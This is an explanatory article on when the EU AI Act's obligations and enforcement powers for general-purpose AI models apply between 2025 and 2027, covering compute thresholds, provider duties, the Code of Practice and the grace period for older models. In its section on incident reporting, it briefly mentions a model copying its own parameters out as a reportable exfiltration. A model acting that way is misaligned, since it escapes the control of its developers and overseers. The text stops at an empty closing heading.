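# The timetable of EU obligations and enforcement for general-purpose AI models, 2025 to 2027

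## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, like every EU regulation, binds companies directly without the need for national laws. Most of it concerns AI systems, the products that people and organisations use, and it sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives examples in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Act bans software that detects employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It sets detailed requirements for systems at border controls, and it requires chatbot makers to tell users that they are not talking to a person. It sets no requirements for other systems, which the Commission estimated, when preparing its proposal,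 would make up 85% of the total.

A separate part of the Act, Chapter V, covers the models inside such products. The language model behind a chatbot is not itself an AI system under the Act, because it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Models have their own chapter because one model can be used in many products, and the companies that make those products have to understand the model to meet their own obligations. A company that trains a model and builds its own chatbot on it is responsible for both, while a company that builds a product on another company's model is normally responsible only for the product.

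### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition describes these models more than it gives a test for identifying them, so a developer with a mid-sized model might not be able to tell from it whether the law applies.

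The European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules began to apply. Under the guidelines' working test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic a computer performs, and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

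The 10^23 FLOP threshold derives loosely from the Act's preamble. According to the preamble, models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data. Training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so a single threshold in FLOP reflects both, and developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on plenty of data. The Commission had suggested a different value in its public consultation. It changed the value after deciding that several of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research with less than 10^23 FLOP, did not represent what the Act should cover. The condition about language rests on the view that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and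 that no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech, or only sharpen images, falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the compute threshold is covered if it can competently handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so companies have a fairly strong reason to follow them.

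The duties fall on the provider, which is the company, public body or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A is still the provider if it uploads its model to a repository hosted by company C.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission interprets this to include release through a download, a cloud service, a phone app, a website chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The date of placement determines which deadline applies to the model.

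The rules apply wherever the provider is based. If a developer outside the EU supplies a model only to another non-EU company, and that company sells a product containing the model in the EU, the model is on the EU market and its developer is the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that made the product is the provider instead. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it thinks few modifications currently reach this. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification.

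The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts other purely internal use. Recitals are part of the Act's preamble and guide interpretation, but do not create duties themselves. The same recital says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", while the definition in Article 3 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The text does not make clear how these passages fit together for a very capable model that a company uses internally but does not release.

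### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds a second set of duties for the most advanced models. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

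*Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rough threshold for being general-purpose at all. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

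Providers count computation differently for the two thresholds. For 10^23, they count the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For 10^25, they generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, research that only informs the researchers, and the training of a parent model whose outputs it used to train the new one, a process called distillation. The exclusion for parent models looks generous, since a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability for a fraction of the compute. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%.

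A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the compute, does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, so they do not help a provider contest the presumption.

The meaning of "most advanced" also changes as the best models improve, whereas 10^25 is a fixed number. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Luca Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Its overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations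 under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as under review, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Until the Commission changes it, a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models will probably cover a growing number that are some way behind them.

### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text:

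- to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and to hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works;
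- to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

On paper, the documentation for authorities is the most demanding of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's architecture, training process, data for training, validation and testing, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

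Providers of models with systemic risk have all of these obligations and additional ones. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins. A provider can therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. The provider must give the total to two significant digits and explain how it calculated the figure.

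The remaining duties are in Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks the model could pose at EU level, from development onwards. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

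The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, as an incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies the same list to models and interprets the reporting duty as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, even when the model itself copies them.

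### The Commission, the AI Office and the Code of Practice

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but only the Commission has authority over general-purpose models. Lawmakers restated this in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. Legally, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission.

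A national authority that needs a provider's documentation for its own supervision can ask the Office to request it, and a company that has built on a model can lodge a reasoned complaint against the model's provider. The Omnibus also widened the Office's remit over products. The Office now supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with exceptions such as certain systems from police forces and banks. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the Office's enforcement work, subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, but sets no amount.

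Article 53 lists what a provider must produce but gives little guidance on how much is enough, and Article 55 is vaguer. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, which drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. The AI Office is to review it at least every two years.

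The main benefit of signing the Code is a simpler way to show compliance. The Commission and the member states have assessed the Code as adequate, so the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow it, and may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

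Signing the Code does not give a provider legal immunity. A provider gets a formal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification from the European standards bodies. The Code was always a stopgap until such standards exist. The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, but the Omnibus removed that option, on the reasoning that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

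According to the European Commission's guidelines, the obligations apply from 2 August 2025, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

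## How the Act sets the dates

The dates in the Commission's guidelines come from two articles of the Act. Article 113 sets the date when each part of the Act begins to apply, and Article 111(3) gives extra time to providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Model providers have a first year in which the Commission cannot act against them. This year is not stated explicitly in any article, but follows from a default date, a short list of exceptions, and the chapters that contain the relevant articles.

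### Entry into force and application

A regulation enters into force when it becomes part of EU law, and it applies from the day people have to follow it. The AI Act was published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July 2024. Under Article 113, it entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024. Article 113 also sets 2 August 2026 as the date of application for every article not covered by its list of exceptions.

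Point (b), the exception for general-purpose models, brings forward five parts of the Act to 2 August 2025: Section 4 of Chapter III (bodies that certify high-risk AI systems), Chapter V (general-purpose models), Chapter VII (governance), Chapter XII (penalties) and Article 78 (confidentiality). The providers' obligations are all in Chapter V, so they have applied since that day.

Point (b) ends with the words "with the exception of Article 101". Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models. Because of the exception, it applies from the default date, while the rest of Chapter XII applied from August 2025. The chapter's other articles did not allow fines on these providers for breaching their duties in Chapter V. Article 100 concerns fines on EU institutions. The fines in Article 99, for which national authorities are responsible, cover banned practices and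 a list of duties relating to AI systems, which does not include the duties in Chapter V.

The amendments of July 2026 changed other dates in Article 113 but left the wording of point (b) as it was in the 2024 version, which the website *EU AI Act* reproduces. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the amendments by the law firm A&O Shearman, also lists the August 2025 date, still with the exception for Article 101.

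### Where the enforcement powers stand

The Commission's powers to supervise and investigate model providers are in Articles 88 to 94, separate from the obligations in Chapter V and the fines in Chapter XII. These articles are at the end of Chapter IX ("Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance"), which otherwise deals mostly with AI systems. Point (b) does not list Chapter IX, so the powers apply from the default date, 2 August 2026.

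Point (b) does bring forward one article from Chapter IX, the confidentiality rule in Article 78. This suggests that leaving out the rest of the chapter was more than an oversight.

The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it, has the following dates:

| Provision | Content | Date | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters I and II | Scope, definitions, banned practices | 2 February 2025 (two bans added in 2026: 2 December 2026) | Article 113(a) |
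| Chapter V (Articles 51–56) | Classification of general-purpose models, providers' obligations, codes of practice | 2 August 2025 | Article 113(b) |
| Chapter VII | AI Office, board of member states, scientific panel, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Article 113(b) |
| Chapter III, Section 4; Article 78 | Certification bodies; confidentiality | 2 August 2025 | Article 113(b) |
| Articles 99 and 100 | National penalties; fines on EU institutions | 2 August 2025 | Article 113(b) |
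| Articles 102–110 | Amendments to other EU laws | 27 July 2026 | Article 113(d) |
| Articles 88–94 | Supervision of model providers: complaints, alerts, information requests, evaluations, measures | 2 August 2026 | Default date |
| Article 101 | Fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | Default date, through the exception in Article 113(b) |
| Article 111(3) | Deadline for providers of older models to comply | 2 August 2027 | Article 111(3) |
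| Chapter III, Sections 1–3 | High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | Article 113(c) |

The Act's rules on general-purpose models are split across several chapters, so some related provisions took effect a year apart. From August 2025, Article 53 required a provider to give the AI Office its technical documentation on request, but the formal power to request documents and information, in Article 91, applied only from August 2026. If the Office asked for documentation in the meantime, the provider had a legal duty to supply it, but the Commission could not compel it to. The article founding the scientific panel is in Chapter VII and applied from 2025, but Article 90, on the panel's formal alerts about risky models, is in Chapter IX and applied from August 2026. Article 89, which gives companies that build products on a model the right to lodge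 a complaint against its provider, also applied only from August 2026.

The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it could already take one kind of formal decision from 2 August 2025, under Article 52 of Chapter V, on classifying models as having systemic risk. These decisions include designating models and ruling on providers' challenges to the presumption of systemic risk. Either can determine whether a provider has the additional duties in Article 55, so the Commission could increase a provider's obligations a year before it could enforce any of them.

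### A model released on 1 September 2025

Suppose an American company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to customers in the EU through an API from 1 September 2025. The Act presumes that the model has systemic risk because its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

The company's obligations begin before the release. Under the guidelines, any provider that was already training a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025, or planning to, was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 August. By the release date, the company also needs a representative in the EU and must meet the duties in Article 53, including publishing a training summary, and the additional duties in Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reducing its systemic risks.

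The company cannot rely on the 2027 deadline. It probably did most of the training before the rules applied, but the deadline depends on when a provider places its model on the market. If the company had released the same model on 1 August 2025, a month earlier, it would have had two more years.

In October 2025 the company has still not published its training summary, so it is already breaking the law. The Commission can write to the company, discuss the problem with it, ask for the technical documentation required by Article 53, and rule on the model's classification if the company contests it. But the Commission cannot use its formal powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures, and it cannot impose a fine.

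By October 2026 the company's obligations have not changed since October 2025, but all of the Commission's powers now apply. If the summary is still missing, the Commission can request that the company publish it, and can fine the company if it finds that the failure was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3% would be only €6 million.

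### Why the legislators chose this order

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 set a general period of 24 months before application and had no chapter on general-purpose models. In 2022 France, then chair of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed lengthening this period to 36 months. According to *French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, the aim was to give member states more time to prepare. The final Act went back to 24 months for most provisions. The debate over the general date was thus mainly about national preparation, which has little bearing on general-purpose models because only the Commission supervises them.

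The arrangement for models took shape in the last weeks of 2023, before the final negotiation between the Council and the European Parliament. A compromise draft of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), put the providers' duties in a new title and the supervision of providers in a new chapter of the title on market surveillance, next to the enforcement rules for AI systems. The final Act kept this separation, which is why Articles 88 to 94 are in Chapter IX.

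In that draft, the article on fines was in the supervision chapter too. Fines would begin "[one year]" after the Commission had published the necessary implementing acts (its detailed procedural rules), so that providers would have "sufficient time to adapt". The square brackets indicate that the length of this period was still undecided. Because the period ran from the implementing acts, the Commission could have delayed its own power to fine by being slow to write them.

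There was also political pressure for a delay. France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models, and wanted no sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* (2023). The negotiators kept the binding rules and made the codes a complement to them. The year without fines was close to what the three governments had asked for. It was probably in part a concession made in return for binding rules, although the drafts justify the delay only by the providers' need to adapt.

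The political agreement of December 2023 settled the timing. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note to the member states' ambassadors, gives 24 months for most of the Act, 6 months for the bans and 12 months for the five subjects now in point (b): certification bodies, governance, general-purpose models, confidentiality and penalties. It also describes "an additional grace period" for providers, because the Commission cannot impose fines in the first year after the rules apply. By then the article on these fines had moved from the part on supervision to the part on penalties, which was due to apply early, so postponing the fines required an express exception.

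The note explains the delay to fines but not the delay to the investigative powers. It does not list supervision among the five early subjects, so the governments could have inferred that supervision would start later, but nobody seems to have defended that choice separately. One possible practical reason is that the November draft required the Commission to state the fines for failing to comply whenever it requested information or access to a model. If the investigative powers had applied a year before the fines, these requests would have cited penalties the Commission could not yet impose. Still, the power to demand documents is useful even without fines, and the legislators could have introduced a weaker version of the investigative powers earlier.

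Recital 179 of the Act gives the official reasons for the staging. The bans came first because the banned practices pose an unacceptable risk, and because an early ban could affect other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, before the authorities could enforce it. The rules on governance and certification had to apply early so that the institutions would be working by August 2026. For general-purpose models, the recital cites the rapid pace of technological progress and adoption. Clifford Chance's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a law firm's briefing written ten days after the deal, called the reported acceleration of the model rules "business critical".

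Article 56(9) required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after entry into force and three months before the obligations applied. According to recital 179, this was to let providers demonstrate compliance on time. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, the Commission could adopt common rules for all providers by implementing act, so that they would not have to rely indefinitely on the general wording of Articles 53 and 55.

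The Act's intervals were fixed before its calendar dates. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), drawn up by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum when Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, shows the codes due nine months after entry into force and the model rules applying after twelve. Its dates were based on entry into force in May or June, which put the deadline for the codes in the first quarter of 2025. Publication in July 2024 moved every date later. The Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, about two months after the deadline, when most of the time providers were meant to have for studying it had passed.

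### Two common errors

The obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Some people believe the obligations also began on 2 August 2026, because Article 113 gives that date for the Act as a whole and the enforcement powers started then. A provider that released a model in January 2026 without documentation was in breach from the day of release, and it had no further adjustment period once the enforcement powers began. The Commission states in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement in the first year does not affect whether the obligations apply.

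Loose use of "entry into force" adds to the confusion. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's notice of 1 August 2025, announced that the model rules would "enter into force" the next day. The rules had already been in force for exactly a year, and the next day was when they began to apply. The notice correctly gives August 2026 as the date from which the rules are enforceable for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

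Only models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply; a model released on 2 August 2025 counts as new. The later date can cause confusion because the original Act used it for several purposes. In Article 111(3) it is the deadline for older models, and in Article 113 it was the date of application for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for products to 2 August 2028 and left the one for older models unchanged. Its recital 1, describing the timetable before the amendments, refers to "all rules entering into application by 2 August 2027", which a reader could easily take to mean that nothing binds model providers until then.

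## Models already on the market before 2 August 2025

Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline is the same regardless of a model's size or risk, so it covers both a small language model from 2023 and the most capable models of July 2025. It applies to all the duties in Chapter V, from the training summary to the evaluations that providers of models with systemic risk must carry out.

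When the enforcement powers began, providers of older models still had a year left in their grace period. Stan (2026) reported the change in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, under a headline ending "The grace period is over," which was true only for models released since August 2025.

The preceding paragraph of the Act, Article 111(2), treats older high-risk AI systems differently. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A company could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool indefinitely without the rules applying to it, as long as its design did not change significantly.

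Providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by August 2027, even if the models have not changed. Article 111(3) does not mention changes, so nothing in its wording ends the extra time early when a provider updates a model. Legislators included a condition about design changes in Article 111(2), which gives some support to the view that they left it out of Article 111(3) on purpose. But the Act does not explain how much a provider can change a model before it becomes a different one, and the deadline depends on this.

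### When an updated model is still the same model

Developers usually keep changing a language model after they release it. They typically pre-train it on a very large amount of text and other data, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular skills or behaviour. Over the next year or two they may release several improved versions, compress them so that they need less computing power, or combine the weights (the trained parameters) of different versions. In section 2.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate one model from the next, and it decided to interpret "model" broadly.

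Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle.

The Commission needed this concept mainly for models with systemic risk, because the Act's preamble expects their providers to assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. For a new model, the broad interpretation lets the provider update one set of documents instead of starting again with each version. It also means the safety duties continue between releases.

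Paragraph 109 of the guidelines applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider that released a model in May 2025 can therefore keep training it and releasing new versions in 2026 without having to comply any sooner.

Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), a briefing published the day before the obligations began, was more cautious. The law firm thought the guidelines gave only partial answers. It said they "lend weight to an argument" that the original provider keeps the extra time after modifying a model, and it advised companies to weigh all the relevant documents where the position was unclear. This caution seems reasonable because the guidelines are not binding and recital 97 of the Act refers to fine-tuning models "into new models". The Commission quotes this recital when discussing modifications by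 other companies, but a court could also apply it to the original provider.

Clifford Chance also noted that the Commission had considered a stricter rule in earlier working documents. Under that rule, a provider that modified its own model using more than a third of the original training compute would have created a distinct model. The final guidelines apply this threshold only when another company modifies the model.

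### How the rule sorts particular models

The table shows how the Commission's approach applies to some typical cases.

| Case | Status | Obligations due |
|---|---|---|
| A 2026 update from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market in March 2025 | Older model | 2 August 2027 |
| Training ends in spring 2025 and the first EU release is in October 2025 | New model | By release |
| The same, except that an early version was on sale in the EU in July 2025 | Older model | 2 August 2027 |
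| A new large pre-training run in 2026, sold under the name of a 2024 model | New model | By release |
| Another company modifies an older model in 2026, using more than a third of its original compute | The other company is the provider of the modified model | By release, for the modification only |

The first case is the most favourable to providers. Suppose a company used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the March 2025 model and another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it for the 2026 update. The abandoned draft would have treated the update as a new model, because the extra training is two-thirds of the original amount. Under the final guidelines, the company has until August 2027 to comply, even if the update is far more capable than the original.

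The extra training could also take an older model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to track a model's total training compute throughout its lifecycle and to notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold. It does not say whether this applies to an older model that passes the threshold in 2026. Notification is among the obligations that Article 111(3) postpones, so it can probably wait, although the Commission might then not know for a year that the model has done so.

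The second and third cases differ only in whether a version of the model was already on the EU market. A release in the United States alone would not count. An outsider who knows when a company trained and released a model cannot always tell which deadline applies, because the deadline also depends on what else the company has made from the same pre-training run.

In the fourth case the name is irrelevant, because a new large pre-training run begins a new lifecycle. A model is harder to classify if its provider takes an older model's weights and continues pre-training on a year's worth of new data. This looks like further development of the same model, but a long enough continuation could also count as a large pre-training run of its own. The guidelines do not set a minimum size for a "large" run. The Commission also mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between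 models unclear, but does not explain whether a small model trained on an older model's outputs has the same deadline as the older model. It presumably does not if it had its own large pre-training run.

The date a model's training summary is due can depend on information that only the developer has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, and described it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which had been available since May. If both models come from the same pre-training run, the summary for Opus 4.1 is not due until August 2027, but if Anthropic carried out a new run, it was due by the day of release. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of training summaries kept by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, includes Opus 4.1 among the models whose mandatory summary the Lab could not find, though the Lab describes its list of missing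 summaries as preliminary.

It can also be uncertain whether two clearly new models share a lifecycle. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepted that one summary might be enough if Luna was the base model for Sol, but planned to treat such models as separate in future, partly because both are advanced enough to have systemic risk. OpenAI has a fairly good reply, because under the guidelines a model's systemic risk does not affect where its lifecycle begins.

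### When another company modifies an older model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is the rough test for this. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would have treated modifications of large models more strictly.

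The guidelines do not specify which deadline applies when a third party modifies a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. Clifford Chance concluded that the rules should apply immediately to a third party that significantly changes such a model after that date. This fits the wording of Article 111(3), which gives extra time to providers of models already on the market before that date, because the modified model was placed on the market later.

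If a company other than the original provider takes an older model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, trains it further with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and releases the result, it must document the modification, publish a summary of the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The original provider could do the same training and have no obligations until August 2027. If the original model has systemic risk, the company that modified it also immediately takes on the duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

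A modifier also has to know how much compute the original provider used, which the provider of an older model does not yet have to document. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the example, the modifier's threshold would fall from 1 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^22, a thirtieth of the original. Companies that build on older models therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, although the provider can refuse for now.

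A customer may instead fine-tune a model through the provider's API, without access to its weights. According to the Commission, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. The provider might then count as the modifier, in which case the fine-tuned version would stay within the older model's lifecycle.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If GPT-5 is a new model, its training summary was due by that day. In December, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece by the European think tank Open Future, noted that OpenAI had published only a very brief description of the training data, in the model card released with GPT-5. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI still had not published a summary that followed the official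 template by March 2026. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab, found the same of the other major providers that had updated their models.

OpenAI's summaries for two later models date from the last days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after GPT-5.2 went on the EU market. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was on time, dated 2 September, the day before the model's release.

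None of the three documents covers GPT-5. In the GPT-5.2 document, OpenAI states that the model is not a modification of a prior model, and that the information covers GPT-5.2 and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This wording follows the Commission's concept of a model lifecycle and excludes earlier releases. The document mentions GPT-5 only as one of the models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-5.2.

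As of December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's list did not include GPT-5 among either the models with summaries or those without them. It did list GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI released for download two days before GPT-5, as missing a summary.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI considers GPT-5 a later version of a model it was already selling in the EU before August 2025, which would give it until August 2027. This is speculation, and OpenAI does not seem to have made the argument in public. In its help-centre article *EU AI Act*, the company says in general terms that it publishes summaries for its general-purpose models under Article 53. An unsigned article, *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026), mentions that the news site Euractiv reported the apparent lack of a GPT-5 summary as early as August 2025, but it includes no reply from OpenAI. The article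 is weak evidence because it is unreliable on some other points of the Act.

The Commission does not seem to have taken a public position on GPT-5 either. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission questioned whether leading companies in general were meeting the requirements. Its first information requests under the new powers, in August 2026, also covered copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the companies. Under the Commission's own guidelines, OpenAI has owed the summary since 7 August 2025 unless GPT-5 shares a pre-training run with an earlier EU release, which the Commission can find out by asking OpenAI.

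### What is due by August 2027, and what the Commission excuses

By the deadline, the provider of an older model must meet the same obligations as the provider of a new one. The documents must describe the model as it is in 2027, including any updates since 2025.

The training summary is likely to be the hardest of the documents to produce years after training. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* is compulsory for every provider. According to Clifford Chance, it has sections on the model in general, the data sources, and how the provider processed the data. The sources include public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, the provider should list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped.

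The GPT-5.2 summary gives an idea of how much detail to expect. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), collected between about 2018 and August 2025. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), and its own crawler, GPTBot. The template asks for domains, but OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as academic repositories and community sites. The AI Accountability Lab graded the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. OpenAI is well funded and the model is recent, so the summary of a 2022 model whose engineers have since left will probably contain less.

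The Commission makes some allowance for this in paragraph 111 of its guidelines. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" data by removing its influence after training, where past actions can no longer be brought into line with the rules. For example, a developer that trained on a newspaper's articles in 2022, although the publisher had reserved its rights, cannot go back and respect the reservation, and removing the articles' influence could mean training the model again from the beginning. The paragraph also covers cases where information about the training data no longer exists, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

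In exchange, the provider must disclose and justify each such gap in its copyright policy and its training summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the condition that the information must be missing despite the provider's "best efforts". A summary with gaps can therefore comply with the Act, but only if it explains them.

The allowance concerns only training data and what a provider would have to do to the model to correct past mistakes. It does not mention evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents or giving information to companies that build on the model, all of which a provider can do in 2027 whatever records it kept in 2022. It does not affect copyright law, since the Commission states that the guidelines concern only the AI Act. A publisher can still sue over the articles, and might find the provider's disclosure useful as evidence.

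The guidelines do not define a disproportionate burden. A small research group could reasonably claim one where a large company could not. The claim should also be much weaker for data that a provider added to an older model after August 2025, because by then the template was available and the provider knew it would eventually have to fill it in.

Some providers have already published summaries for older models. The AI Accountability Lab has found summaries for several of Microsoft's Phi models, a series of small language models that began in 2023, including the first one. Providers can therefore produce a summary for a model that is several years old, at least if it is small. However, the Lab gave the summary for Phi-4, released in December 2024, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the only F on its list.

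### How many older models will be left

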